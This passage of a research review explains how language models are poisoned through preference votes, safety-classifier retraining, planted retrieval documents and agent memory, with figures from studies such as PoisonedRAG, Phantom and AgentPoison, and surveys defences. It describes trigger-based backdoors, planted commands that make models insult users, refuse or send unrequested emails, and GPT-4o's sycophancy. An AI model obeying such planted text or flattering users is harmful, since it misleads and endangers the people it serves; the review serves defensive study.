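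A newer experiment shows a limit of attacks through DPO. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes models trained on data with 10% poisoned pairs, which were meant to make the models speak negatively about AI whenever the topic came up. The attack success rate rose in both models tested, but the learned preference carried over only partly to what they wrote. The DPO loss compares two given answers, and a model can satisfy it while being unlikely to write either. For example, a model that gives the planted answer a probability of one in a million and the other answer one in ten million strongly prefers the planted answer but will almost never write it.

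### Can ordinary users do it with thumbs-up ratings?

Many chat services let users vote answers up or down, and some developers train on the votes. Like Rando and Tramèr's annotator, a user chooses the prompts and judges the answers but cannot write them. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows a way around this limit. The user asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and votes up only the false one. The random choice helps because a vote teaches the model most when the outcome was uncertain. A statement the model never produces can't receive a vote, and one it always produces can't become more likely.

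The main experiments used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single votes instead of pairs. Its loss for one vote is

1 − σ(v·β·[r(x, y) − z])

where v is +1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote. As in DPO, r is the logarithm of the answer's probability relative to the original model. The reference level z takes the place of the missing second answer. A dishonest vote simply reverses the sign of v.

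The researchers simulated one such user's votes and mixed them with ordinary preference data, with the attacker supplying 200 of the 2,000 examples. They trained Zephyr-7B, an open model, on this mix and tested it without the instruction to choose at random.

| What the attacker wanted | False or insecure option chosen from two, before | The same, after | Effect on open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
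| Belief in an invented animal | 5% | 65% | None at this dose |
| Belief in false financial news | 34% | 81% | None at this dose |
| Insecure code | Not reported | 53% | Insecure in 60% of answers |

The multiple-choice figures overstate the attack's success. A model guessing at random would pick the false option half the time, so 53% or 65% may partly reflect lower confidence in the right answer. The open-ended results are closer to what users would experience. The invented animal appeared in no open-ended answers until the researchers poisoned 5,000 of the 10,000 examples, and then it appeared in only 16%. When they instead inserted chosen answers directly into the training data, which an ordinary user cannot do, 93% of open-ended answers contained the falsehood.

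Insecure code is the serious result. The flaw was a setting that turns off a website identity check. The setting is common enough in public code on the web that the model had already learned it, so votes only had to make the model produce it more often. Hillel and colleagues likewise distinguish between strengthening known behaviour and replacing knowledge.

Adding clean feedback from other users gave little protection. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time in the multiple-choice test. This agrees with the evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. However, the result may depend on the training method, KTO. When the researchers repeated the invented-animal experiment with DPO, they reported effects of 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open-ended answers. They call these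 effects comparable to those with KTO, but they are far smaller.

These attacks have no secret trigger. They change the answers that every user receives on a topic, so the topic acts as the trigger. The experiment also assumes that a service would train on a hundred or more strange conversations from one account without noticing. It is unknown whether any company's process would let them through.

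There is better evidence that ratings can change a deployed model at all. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault called sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the fault to too much attention to short-term feedback. The fuller *Expanding on sycophancy* says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Willison (2025) highlights OpenAI's admission in that account that the changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

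The ratings came from millions of honest users rewarding answers they liked, not from an attack on OpenAI. The company had also changed several other things in the same update, so the change in behaviour can't be attributed to the votes alone. The episode shows that a large company trained on raw ratings and that its checks before release did not stop a visible change in behaviour. It doesn't show that a small group could have caused such a change, because these votes reflected a widespread preference and an attacker's votes would be a tiny minority.

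### Safety classifiers that learn from recent attacks

Some developers put a separate classifier in front of a model to block harmful requests. To keep up with new jailbreaks, they can use a method called Rapid Response. When a jailbreak gets past the classifier, another language model writes variations on it, and the developer retrains the classifier on them. Anthropic uses this framework in its safeguards, according to *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026). Because anyone can send a jailbreak, the method lets outsiders influence the training data.

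The researchers tested this attack on LlamaGuard 4, a 12-billion-parameter classifier from Meta. The attacker could influence the examples labelled unsafe, but not the safe examples or any of the labels. Poisoned examples made up at most 1% of the 6,000 training examples, and 18 tampered jailbreaks were enough to supply them.

One aim was to make the classifier miss harmful requests that contained a trigger. With three different triggers, it missed 73%, 87% and 96% of them. For the trigger that reached 87%, a classifier retrained without the poisoned data missed only 6%. The effect was weaker on requests that already used a jailbreak technique, and it varied considerably by technique.

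Other attacks had the opposite aim, which was to make the classifier block harmless requests. After attacks on five academic subjects, it blocked an average of 78% of harmless questions on the targeted subject and 5% on others. For professional law, it blocked 98%. Attacks on a format, such as multiple-choice questions, blocked between 91% and 100% of harmless requests in that format. A company could use such an attack to block mentions of a rival's name, and an operator who checked only the overall rate of false alarms might miss it.

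Huang and colleagues also tried two defences. A language model that inspected incoming jailbreaks missed 10% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the rest. The attack relied on prompt injection against the model that writes the variations, so the second defence replaced that model with one trained to resist injection. False alarms on law then fell from 98% to zero. The researchers tested this replacement on only one subject and against their unchanged attack, and they expect an attacker who adapted to it would do better.

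### Defences for feedback data

A developer can have several people judge each comparison and use the majority's choice. Suppose that honest annotators pick the worse answer a quarter of the time because many comparisons are close. An attacker who judges a comparison alone can always flip its label. If two honest annotators judge it too, the attacker succeeds whenever at least one of them also picks the worse answer, which happens 44% of the time (1 − 0.75²). Keeping only unanimous judgements lowers this to 6%, but it also discards more than half of the comparisons judged by honest groups. Agreement checks work less well the more often honest annotators disagree, so they are most useful when the right answer is obvious. Rando and Tramèr, Baumgärtner and colleagues, Fu and colleagues, and Hillel and colleagues did not test this defence, so estimates of its effect so far come from arithmetic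 rather than experiments.

Rando and Tramèr suggest splitting the annotator's job between one person who writes the prompt and another who ranks the answers. They did not test this either, but it should make their attack considerably harder, because an attacker who plants the trigger would need an accomplice to flip the label. With random pairing, a group that makes up 5% of the annotators would control both halves of only 0.25% of the records. To control 5% of the records, the share at which the attack reached the language model in their experiment, the group would have to make up 22% of the annotators.

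A developer who collects ratings from the public can limit how much each person contributes. If each account could supply at most ten votes to the training data, the 100 poisoned examples that worked in *LLM Hypnosis* would require ten accounts instead of one. Such a limit restricts the number of poisoned examples, which seems to matter more than their share of the data. Collecting more honest votes would reduce only the share. The limit's effectiveness depends on how well the service can recognise when one person holds many accounts, and an attacker can buy accounts or automate them. No published result here shows how low the limit would need to be.

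Training the reward model on comparisons from a trusted source has some experimental support as a defence. Baumgärtner and colleagues had a clean reward model choose among answers from language models they had poisoned. Early in training, it picked few answers that mentioned the planted entity, even though such answers were available and the poisoned reward model preferred them. Once most of the answers mentioned the entity, the clean model chose them too, because it had few alternatives. The team therefore recommends taking the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the SFT data, so that an attacker has to poison both. The experiment only approximated this defence, because they did not train the language models on the clean model's choices.

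A trusted set of comparisons is much less useful for testing a reward model. Rando and Tramèr poisoned 10% of a 7B reward model's data, and it scored 74% on ordinary comparisons, slightly better than the unpoisoned model's 73%. A developer who tested it on trustworthy comparisons without the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

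## How do planted documents change what a retrieval system says?

A planted document takes effect as soon as the index includes it and the system retrieves it for somebody's question, whereas poisoned feedback affects answers only after training.

### From a question to five documents

A retrieval system ranks documents by the formula given earlier, score(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)). It compares lists of numbers called embeddings, which are similar for texts with similar meanings. Sim is often the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If a question about returning a sofa has the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and the shop's returns page has (0.6, 0.8), the score is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A page about cleaning fabric with the embedding (−0.6, 0.8) scores −0.48 + 0.48 = 0.

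If D is the index and E_k(Q; D) is the set of the k highest-scoring documents, then

answer = LLM(Q, E_k(Q; D)).

An attacker who adds a set of planted documents Γ changes D to D ∪ Γ and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) derive two conditions for the attack to work. The retrieval condition is that the planted document must be among the k highest-scoring documents. The generation condition is that the model must give the attacker's answer after reading the document, either by accepting a false statement or by obeying a command.

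A planted document's chance of success is the chance that the system retrieves it, multiplied by the chance that the model then adopts its answer. If these are 90% and 80%, the attack works 72% of the time.

A planted document must be retrieved and must also lead the model to give the false answer, and these two conditions can conflict. A document that only repeats the question would score very high in retrieval but contain no answer for the model to use. A persuasive false article might never be retrieved because its wording is too far from the question.

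Suppose someone asks the furniture shop's assistant, "How long do I have to return a sofa?" The true limit is 30 days, and an attacker has planted five pages that put it at seven. With illustrative scores, the ranking might look like this:

| Rank | Document | Score | Passed to the model when k = 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planted page A | 0.91 | Yes |
| 2 | Planted page B | 0.89 | Yes |
| 3 | Planted page C | 0.86 | Yes |
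| 4 | The shop's returns page | 0.84 | Yes |
| 5 | Planted page D | 0.82 | Yes |
| 6 | Planted page E | 0.79 | No |
| 7 | Delivery times | 0.71 | No |

The correct page reaches the model, but four pages contradict it. A model that goes by the majority will tell the customer seven days. Adding a million pages about lamps and curtains to the shop's collection would not change the ranking, because none would score above 0.82 for this question. But adding five accurate pages about returns could change it completely.

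### PoisonedRAG: five texts for one question

PoisonedRAG studies an attacker who can't read the existing index or query the language model. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then adds five texts to the index. Zou and colleagues tested one version in which the attacker knows nothing about the retriever, the part of the system that embeds and ranks documents. In the other version, the attacker can read the retriever's weights but not change them.

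Each planted text has two parts, one for each condition. For the generation condition, GPT-4 wrote a passage of about 30 words supporting the false answer. The researchers checked whether a model that saw only this passage would give that answer, and if not, they had GPT-4 try again. This took about two attempts on average. For the retrieval condition, the attacker without access to the retriever put the target question in front of the passage to make the text more similar to the question. The attacker with access started from the question and replaced words to raise the similarity score further.

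The researchers used three standard collections of questions and documents. Natural Questions (NQ) has 2.7 million texts from Wikipedia, HotpotQA has 5.2 million, also from Wikipedia, and MS-MARCO has 8.8 million from the web. They chose 100 target questions from each and set k to 5. Without an attack, the system with Google's PaLM 2 answered 70%, 80% and 83% of these questions correctly. With the attack, it usually gave the attacker's answer:

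| Collection | PaLM 2, retriever unknown | PaLM 2, retriever known | GPT-4, retriever unknown | GPT-4, retriever known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 97% | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| HotpotQA | 99% | 94% | 93% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 91% | 90% | 92% | 91% |

Across eight language models, three collections and both attackers, the attack success rate (ASR) was at least 90% in 43 of 48 cases. The lowest was 74%.

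Knowing the retriever made little difference to the attacker's success. Zou and colleagues write that it helped in most cases, but in their results the ASR was higher in 11 of the 24 comparisons, lower in 10 and unchanged in three. Keeping the retriever secret would therefore have given the operator almost no protection. Knowing it did improve retrieval, and on MS-MARCO the share of the five slots filled by planted texts rose from 89% to 94%. But the word replacements also made the texts less coherent, which may have made them less convincing.

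The researchers counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the output, which overstates some results. When they checked the NQ answers by hand, the success rate against GPT-4 fell from 97% to 92% for the attacker without access and from 99% to 93% for the attacker with access. In one case, the planted text set its false claim in an alternate universe. GPT-4 repeated the claim with that qualification, then gave the correct answer.

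Removing one part of the attack at a time shows how much each condition matters. On NQ, texts containing only the question filled every slot but succeeded 3% of the time. Texts containing only the false passage filled 48% of the slots and succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 97% for the full attack. On HotpotQA, the false passage alone succeeded every time. Text about the right subject can sometimes rank high enough on its own, so an attacker may not need to know the user's exact words.

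The planted texts had little effect on questions the attacker had not targeted. In a test with 1,000 such questions from NQ, when the attacker did not know the retriever, the system retrieved a planted text for 0.3% of the questions and none of the answers changed. When the attacker knew the retriever, the system retrieved a planted text for 0.9% of the questions and the answer changed for 0.4%. An operator who checked the system with ordinary questions would probably notice nothing.

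### Attacks with a single document

Five planted texts can fill all five slots, which leaves the model no true document to read. Zou and colleagues also measured what happens when fewer of the five are planted. The ranges cover the three collections and both attackers:

| Planted texts among the five retrieved | ASR |
|---|---|
| 1 | 35–54% |
| 2 | 56–76% |
| 3 | 75–91% |
| 4 | 87–93% |
| 5 | 93–100% |

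An attack is likely to succeed when planted texts fill most of the retrieval slots, but it can succeed with fewer. One planted text retrieved alongside four others changed the answer in over a third of cases. Some of those four were probably irrelevant to the question, so the planted text was not always competing with four correct answers.

Later attacks try to do more with one text. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents CorruptRAG, which limits the attacker to one planted text per question. According to Lu and colleagues, the text presents the correct answer as outdated and the false one as current. The true documents can then help the attacker, because a model that reads them alongside the planted text may take them for old versions.

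ToxicRAG, Lu and colleagues' own attack, applies this idea in a document written as a story. The document first gives the accepted answer, then describes invented events that overturned it, and finally names a series of authorities that supposedly endorse the new answer. A language model writes the document and checks whether another model call, given only the document and the question, produces the false answer. If it doesn't, the first model revises the document up to twice. The attacker needs to know the question but not the retriever or the language model under attack.

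The researchers tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and limited every attack to one document per question:

| Collection | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG, rewritten by a language model | ToxicRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 30–46% | 73–77% | 86–91% |
| HotpotQA | 22–46% | 55–63% | 74–80% |
| MS-MARCO | 34–43% | 58–62% | 61–63% |

The difference on NQ comes mainly from the generation condition. A text planted by PoisonedRAG ranked first for 90% of the NQ questions and one planted by ToxicRAG for 47%, yet ToxicRAG succeeded at least about twice as often. On MS-MARCO, retrieval limited ToxicRAG's success. The system retrieved a ToxicRAG document for 66% of the questions, and the ASR was almost as high, so the model gave the false answer nearly every time the system retrieved one.

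The indexes in this experiment were tiny because Lu and colleagues kept only the correct documents for the sampled questions. This left 115 to 127 clean passages for NQ, 200 for HotpotQA and 9,139 for MS-MARCO. They then added 100 planted documents, one for each question, which made up almost half of the NQ index and about 1% of the MS-MARCO index. The MS-MARCO index is the closest to a real system, and ToxicRAG had its lowest success and smallest lead there.

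ToxicRAG's lead over other attacks is also uncertain. Across the comparisons, it scored 0 to 11 percentage points above the best competing attack, but each figure comes from one run, and different attacks may have been tested on different questions. In a separate test with apparently the same model, retriever and settings, ToxicRAG's success rate on NQ was 71% rather than 88%. The experiment gives good evidence that one well-written document can be enough, but not that this style of document is the best.

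### Two documents that look harmless alone

ToxicRAG's document states the false answer openly, so a reader who knows the truth could spot it. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the false answer between two documents so that neither contains it.

Suppose an attacker wants the furniture shop's assistant to give seven days as the return limit for Harbour sofas. The attacker plants two pages. One gives seven days as the limit for Oak sofas, and the other says that Harbour and Oak sofas have the same limit. Neither page states a limit for Harbour sofas, but a model that reads both can work out the false answer. Someone who checks only the second page finds no number to verify.

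Each planted document starts with the question and ends with keywords from it, to help the retriever find the document. The researchers also add a suffix that either presents the document as authoritative or instructs the model to link the two statements. These suffixes make the attack less natural than the basic idea suggests, because a label claiming verified status or an instruction about how to reason looks odd in an ordinary web page.

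The test was harder than PoisonedRAG's in one respect. The attacker planted only two documents and the system retrieved ten, so other documents outnumbered the planted ones by four to one. The indexes were the full collections, with millions of documents. With Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash as the language model, the results were:

| Version of the attack | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
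| PoisonedRAG with two documents | 32.3% | 76.2% | 51.3% |
| InceptionRAG without suffixes | 42.0% | 66.0% | 40.0% |
| InceptionRAG with random suffixes | 50.0% | 73.0% | 41.3% |
| InceptionRAG with one optimised pair for all questions | 50.0% | 65.0% | 22.0% |
| InceptionRAG with suffixes adapted to each question | 88.0% | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The split claim alone was no better overall than PoisonedRAG. The large gain came with suffixes adapted to each question. Zhang and colleagues credit much of this gain to an algorithm for finding suffixes that work on many questions, but on this model those suffixes did no better than random ones. The last step seems to be what matters, in which the attacker tries up to 25 variations of a suffix on each target question and keeps one that works.

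For that step, the attacker must be able to question the target system, paste the two documents into the question and see the answer, which the PoisonedRAG attacker can't do. Such access is realistic for a public chatbot but not for a company's internal assistant, unless the attacker works there.

Models that reason better may be more vulnerable to this attack, because a model has to combine the two statements before it can draw the false conclusion. On NQ, the attack succeeded 88% of the time with Gemini-2.0-Flash and 46% with the much smaller Llama-2-7B, and Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern across other models. But the models also differ in age, developer and training, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these factors from the effect of size.

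### Documents that wait for a trigger

PoisonedRAG, ToxicRAG and InceptionRAG target particular questions, so an attacker who wanted to damage a brand this way would have to anticipate every question about it. A planted document works more like a backdoor if the system retrieves it whenever a query contains a chosen word, regardless of the rest of the query.

Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom*, built such a document. They took a set of unrelated queries q₁ to q_n and made a second version of each with the trigger added. They then adjusted part of the document, p, to minimise

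(1/n) · Σ [sim(p, q_j) − sim(p, q_j + trigger)].

The first term lowers the document's similarity to ordinary queries, and the second raises its similarity to queries that contain the trigger. Repeating the trigger in the document didn't work, because the system never retrieved that document. The rest of the document holds a command and, for some models, a string that makes the model more likely to follow it. Phantom therefore depends on the model following a command in the document, whereas PoisonedRAG depends on it treating the document's false claims as true.

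The triggers were names that people use in normal questions, such as Netflix, Xbox and LeBron James. The attacker planted one document in the MS-MARCO index, which has over 8 million passages. For each trigger, the researchers tested 25 queries that contained it and repeated the experiment three times. The system failed to retrieve the planted document for at most 10.7% of these queries.

Four open models followed a command to express a hostile opinion about the named brand or person in 80% to 96% of cases, and never expressed one without the attack. When the command was to refuse to answer, they refused in 67% to 100% of cases. Those rates overstate the attack's effect, because the prompt already led some models to decline when they were unsure, and they refused up to 57% of queries without the attack. The effect was smallest for Gemma-7B with the trigger "spotify", where refusals rose from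 57% to 67%.

It was harder to get the models to follow more harmful commands. Vicuna-7B insulted the user in 52% of cases and Llama-3-8B produced a threat in 28%, but both results required the researchers to optimise the string that weakens the model's safeguards. With access to an email tool, Llama-3-8B sent an email nobody had asked for in 64% of cases.

In their main tests, Chaudhari and colleagues assumed that the attacker could read the weights of both the retriever and the language model, but the attacker changed neither. Some other attacks modify the retriever's parameters. TrojanRAG (Cheng and colleagues, 2024) trains the retriever to link triggers with planted passages, so the attacker has to supply a tampered retriever as well as the documents. Zhang and colleagues list DISARMRAG as another attack of this kind. Deleting the planted documents is not enough to undo such attacks,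 because the altered retriever could still retrieve new ones.

| Attack | What brings the planted text up | Texts planted | Retriever's weights altered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | One target question | 5 per question | No |
| ToxicRAG | One target question | 1 per question | No |
| InceptionRAG | One target question | 2 per question | No |
| Phantom | Any query with the trigger | 1 per trigger | No |
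| TrojanRAG | Any query with a trigger | Several | Yes |

### Agent memory

Many agents keep records of earlier tasks and look up similar ones before starting a new one. This memory is a retrieval index that the agent writes itself. The same formula ranks the records, and an attacker has to meet the same two conditions, but the model's output may now be an action.

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea of a trigger to such memories. The attacker inserts a few records of bad actions, then searches for a trigger phrase that gives any request containing it an embedding close to those of the inserted records and far from normal ones. A triggered request then retrieves the bad examples, and the agent imitates them. As in Phantom, the attacker trains neither the retriever nor the language model. But the trigger is an unusual phrase instead of a common name, so someone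 has to put it into the request.

An outsider normally can't edit a company's document collection, but an agent with memory may store a record of any conversation, including one with an attacker. If users share the memory, the attacker only has to talk to the agent to leave a record that others can retrieve. The agent may also save the results of a task that a bad record influenced, so deleting the original record may not end its effect.

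An agent's ordinary document search seems somewhat harder to poison. Zou and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG against an agent that could search a document collection several times before answering. The attack success rate fell to 72% on NQ, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS-MARCO. One likely reason is that the agent writes its own search queries, which match the target question less closely.

### How realistic are the tests?

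The size of the index gives little protection. Zou and colleagues repeated their attack on a 2018 copy of English Wikipedia, divided into 21 million passages, and the attacker who didn't know the retriever still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time. As in the furniture example, a planted document competes only with the best documents on the same question, so unrelated ones don't affect its rank. This resembles the near-constant number of poisoned examples needed in training, but here the result follows directly from how the system ranks documents.

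Competition from true documents matters more. When the system retrieved 50 texts instead of five, only about a tenth of them were planted, and PoisonedRAG's success rate on HotpotQA fell to 41%. That is still high for so few planted texts, perhaps because most of the other 45 didn't answer the question. Well-covered subjects should be safer than obscure ones, where a single planted page may be the only page with an answer.

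Planted documents usually still work when the target question is worded differently. When GPT-4 rephrased the target questions, the success rate of the attacker who didn't know the retriever fell from 97% to 87% on NQ, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. InceptionRAG's two documents both remained among the ten retrieved for almost every rewritten question.

All these experiments assume the attacker can add documents to the index. How hard that is depends on the index. Anyone can publish a web page, though a search engine may rank it too low to matter. Wikipedia's editors may remove a false statement before a system copies the page, but Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could tamper with 6.5% of its articles. For an assistant that searches the files on a user's own computer, Chaudhari and colleagues note that an email attachment or a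 download could be enough to plant a document. Adding one to a company's internal collection might require an insider.

Another weakness of the evidence is that the models tested were old or small. Zou and colleagues presented their work at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, but tested models such as PaLM 2, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The models attacked in ToxicRAG had at most 8 billion parameters. A newer model might detect a contradiction between its sources and warn the user, or it might follow the sources more faithfully and be easier to mislead. InceptionRAG's results suggest that more capable models aren't necessarily safer, but these experiments don't establish current success rates.

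### Evidence from systems in use

Chaudhari and colleagues attacked a released product, NVIDIA's ChatRTX, which answers questions about files on the user's computer. They didn't know which retriever it used and prepared their document using a different one. When a query contained the trigger "Xbox", the planted document ranked first and the program gave a hostile answer. In a second test, the files were a public set of Enron emails, and a query containing the trigger "credit" made the program print the emails it had retrieved. The researchers reported both attacks to NVIDIA. These were demonstrations, so they don't give a success rate, and the researchers placed the documents on their own machine.

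The Pravda network, the group of Russian-linked sites that INSS described, plants content on a much larger scale. In March 2025 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers, and 56 of the 450 answers linked to the network's articles. In a study published later that year in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, Alyukov and colleagues found that only 5% of the answers they collected from four chatbots repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites.

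The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard asked only about claims it knew the network had spread, and some of its prompts assumed the claim was true or asked for help promoting it. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references they found mainly to a lack of reliable coverage of some subjects. This fits the experiments, in which planted text is most effective when few true documents compete with it. Neither study shows how often ordinary users see the network's claims.

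A link to a Pravda article is good evidence that the chatbot retrieved it while answering. A false claim without a link is harder to trace, because the model may have learned it in training or retrieved it from another page that repeated it. Asking again with web search turned off would help to distinguish training from retrieval. If the claim disappears, retrieval was probably responsible, and if it remains, the model either learned it in training or is guessing. The date of the claim can also help, since a model can't have learned a story in training if it was invented after the training data ends.

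An operator can block a site from search results within minutes, which stops its pages from reaching the model, but the block doesn't remove text the model has already learned.

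## How well can a retrieval index be protected?

An operator can block a site only after identifying it as the source of the problem. Other defences act earlier, by controlling who can add documents to the index, filtering retrieved documents, or limiting how much any one document can affect the answer.

Most attacks on retrieval systems start at the index, but few defences act there. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 135 works published up to April 2026. Of the 64 that mainly present attacks, 42 describe attacks that start by adding content to the index. Of the 56 that mainly present defences, only four describe defences that act at that stage, and two of those trace bad answers back to stored documents instead of keeping bad documents out.

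### Who may write to the index

An attacker who can't write to the index can't plant a document. The furniture shop could let only two named employees edit its policy pages. It could also keep customer reviews in a separate index that the assistant doesn't search when it answers questions about returns.

Provenance records show who supplied a document and whether anyone has changed it since. For example, the supplier can sign a short code computed from the text, and any later change to the text produces a different code. Xu and colleagues describe two systems that use provenance. D-RAG applies provenance and access controls to the index, and Proof-Carrying Answers attaches cryptographic provenance to the evidence behind each answer.

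A valid signature proves where a text came from, but the text can still be false. A dishonest employee, or someone who has stolen an employee's password, can sign a false returns page. If the index copies Wikipedia, the records will correctly show that an attacker's edit came from Wikipedia.

An operator who indexes the open web can't choose the writers, but can weigh their reputation. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes RAGRank, which adds the authority of the source to the retrieval score. A page on an unknown site then has to match the question more closely to be retrieved. An attacker can get around this by publishing on a respected site that accepts contributions. The method also lowers the rank of honest new sites.

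An operator could also allow each source only one of the five retrieved documents, so an attacker using PoisonedRAG would need five sources to get all five texts retrieved. Attackers can register several sites, but each one adds to the cost. Few studies have measured how well such controls work, and the main argument for them is that the attacks need write access.

### Why filters miss fluent text

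A perplexity filter removes documents that a language model finds hard to predict. It can catch text that contains a computer-optimised string, such as Phantom's documents, because the string's tokens look almost random. But most other planted documents are written by a language model, which chooses tokens it considers likely, so their perplexity is almost bound to be low. *TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Shafran and colleagues which found that planted passages are often more fluent than genuine web text.

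Suppose the shop's returns page has a perplexity of 25, a page of product codes 60, a misspelt customer review 90 and a planted page 15. Any perplexity limit low enough to remove the planted page would also remove the other three. A filter that instead removed very fluent text would delete carefully edited pages and legitimate pages that staff had drafted with a language model.

Similarity to the question is no better for detecting planted documents, because the retriever selects genuine and planted documents alike for being similar to the question. In the earlier ranking of pages about sofa returns, some planted pages scored above the genuine one and others below it, so no similarity cutoff separates them.

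Clustering compares documents with each other. Five texts written to support the same false answer tend to have similar embeddings, so they form a tight group. There is no group to detect if the attacker plants only one document. Legitimate documents can also form tight groups, for example when many newspapers print the same agency report.

According to Xu and colleagues, recent attacks produce fluent text that fits the collection, but many defences still assume that poisoned text is abnormal or easy to separate from clean text. They recommend signals that don't depend on odd wording, such as a document's provenance or its causal influence on the answer.

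### SeCon-RAG: clusters, meaning and conflicts

Si, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SeCon-RAG*, combine clustering with a check of meaning. A language model extracts each document's entities, its purpose and the relations between the entities. A second prompt compares this structure with those of verified documents, ten for each dataset, which the researchers chose by hand. The system removes a document only if it belongs to a tight cluster and also differs from the verified examples. (The printed formula for the cluster test selects loosely grouped documents, the opposite of what the text describes, so anyone rebuilding the system should check the code.)

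In a second stage, the language model checks whether each retrieved document is consistent with the question, the other documents and its own knowledge. It then answers from the documents that pass this check.

The researchers tested the system against PoisonedRAG at several poisoning levels. At the 20% level, presumably one text in five was planted. The table shows the ASR without the defence and then with it:

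| Model and poisoning level | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 100% | 68.2% → 0.0% | 81.8% → 2.4% | 64.1% → 1.8% |
| GPT-4o, 20% | 31.8% → 1.0% | 30.5% → 5.5% | 16.4% → 3.6% |
| Qwen-7B, 100% | 93.6% → 2.4% | 98.2% → 2.3% | 87.3% → 4.5% |
| Qwen-7B, 20% | 51.8% → 21.8% | 65.5% → 21.8% | 46.4% → 17.5% |

With Qwen-7B, the lighter attack was much more successful than the heavy one against the defence. A likely reason is that a few planted texts don't form a cluster. The first stage removes only documents that fail both tests, so a planted document needs to pass just one, and a single document easily passes the cluster test.

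The defense then depends on the conflict check, which already seems to contribute most of the protection. In a test with a Mistral model on fully poisoned HotpotQA questions, removing the first stage raised the ASR from 8% to 25%, while removing the conflict check raised it to 56%. The model calls take time. A batch of poisoned NQ questions took 1.06 minutes, compared with 0.67 for TrustRAG, an earlier system that also uses clustering.

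### TRIS: three filters between retrieval and answer

TRIS, from Munir and colleagues, retrieves 50 documents and can apply three checks:

1. The cluster check computes new embeddings with a different model, divides the documents into three groups and keeps the largest.
2. The overlap check removes a document if its first 20 tokens repeat too much of the question.
3. The knowledge check asks a language model to answer without any documents, then removes documents that strongly contradict its answer. It keeps a document if the model is unsure or sees evidence of a legitimate update.

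The normal configuration uses the first two checks and adds the third only when they disagree. Against PoisonedRAG with an unknown retriever, the first two checks cut the attack success rate from 67% to 3% on NQ, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. Accuracy on NQ recovered from 33% to 74%, close to the 76% without an attack. On HotpotQA it recovered only to 58%, compared with 74% without an attack.

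Tests of separate checks on NQ show where the protection comes from:

| Checks in use | ASR, retriever unknown | ASR, retriever known | Time added per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | about 74% | – |
| Cluster | 33% | 57% | 0.01 s |
| Overlap | 4% | about 71% | 0.01 s |
| Cluster and overlap | 3% | 53% | 0.01 s |
| Cluster and knowledge | 11% | 28% | 2.3 s |
| All three | 9% | 28% | 15.2 s |

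The overlap check provides nearly all the protection when the attacker doesn't know the retriever, because that version of PoisonedRAG puts the question at the front of each planted text, and the check detects the copy. An attacker who knows the retriever replaces words in the copied question, and the check then provides almost no protection.

Munir and colleagues expected the second embedding model to help because the attacker had not prepared the texts for it. But when they replaced it with the retriever's own model, the attack success rate did not change by a statistically significant amount on either dataset, which they report as evidence against their reasoning.

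TRIS also depends on retrieving many documents. When it retrieved only five, 85% to 93% of attacks succeeded. The researchers attribute this to unreliable clustering in such a small set. Another likely cause is that TRIS uses the unfiltered documents when its checks remove every document, which may well happen when planted texts fill all five places.

The knowledge check can protect only facts the model learned in training. On ten questions about later events, it made no judgement and kept every document. It would do the same for the furniture shop's return limit, and supplying such information is a main reason for using retrieval.

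### Answering from each document separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a different defence, which doesn't require anyone to recognise the planted document. The system, RobustRAG, has the language model answer from each retrieved document separately and then combines the answers. A planted document can corrupt only the answer drawn from it.

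The simplest way to combine answers is a vote. Let k′ be the number of planted documents among those retrieved. In the worst case, all of them vote for the honest documents' second choice. The honest documents' first choice is therefore certain to win if

(votes for first choice) − (votes for second choice) > k′,

counting only the honest documents' votes. Suppose the shop's assistant retrieves five documents about returning a sofa, and the planted ones say seven days:

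| Honest documents | Planted documents | Honest lead | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 30, 30 | 7, 7 | 3, more than 2 | 30 days wins 3–2, guaranteed |
| 30, 30, no answer | 7, 7 | 2, not more than 2 | 2–2 tie, no guarantee |
| 30, 30, 7 (an old page) | 7, 7 | 1, less than 2 | 7 days wins 3–2 |
| 30, 30 | 7, 7, 7 | 2, less than 3 | 7 days wins 3–2 |

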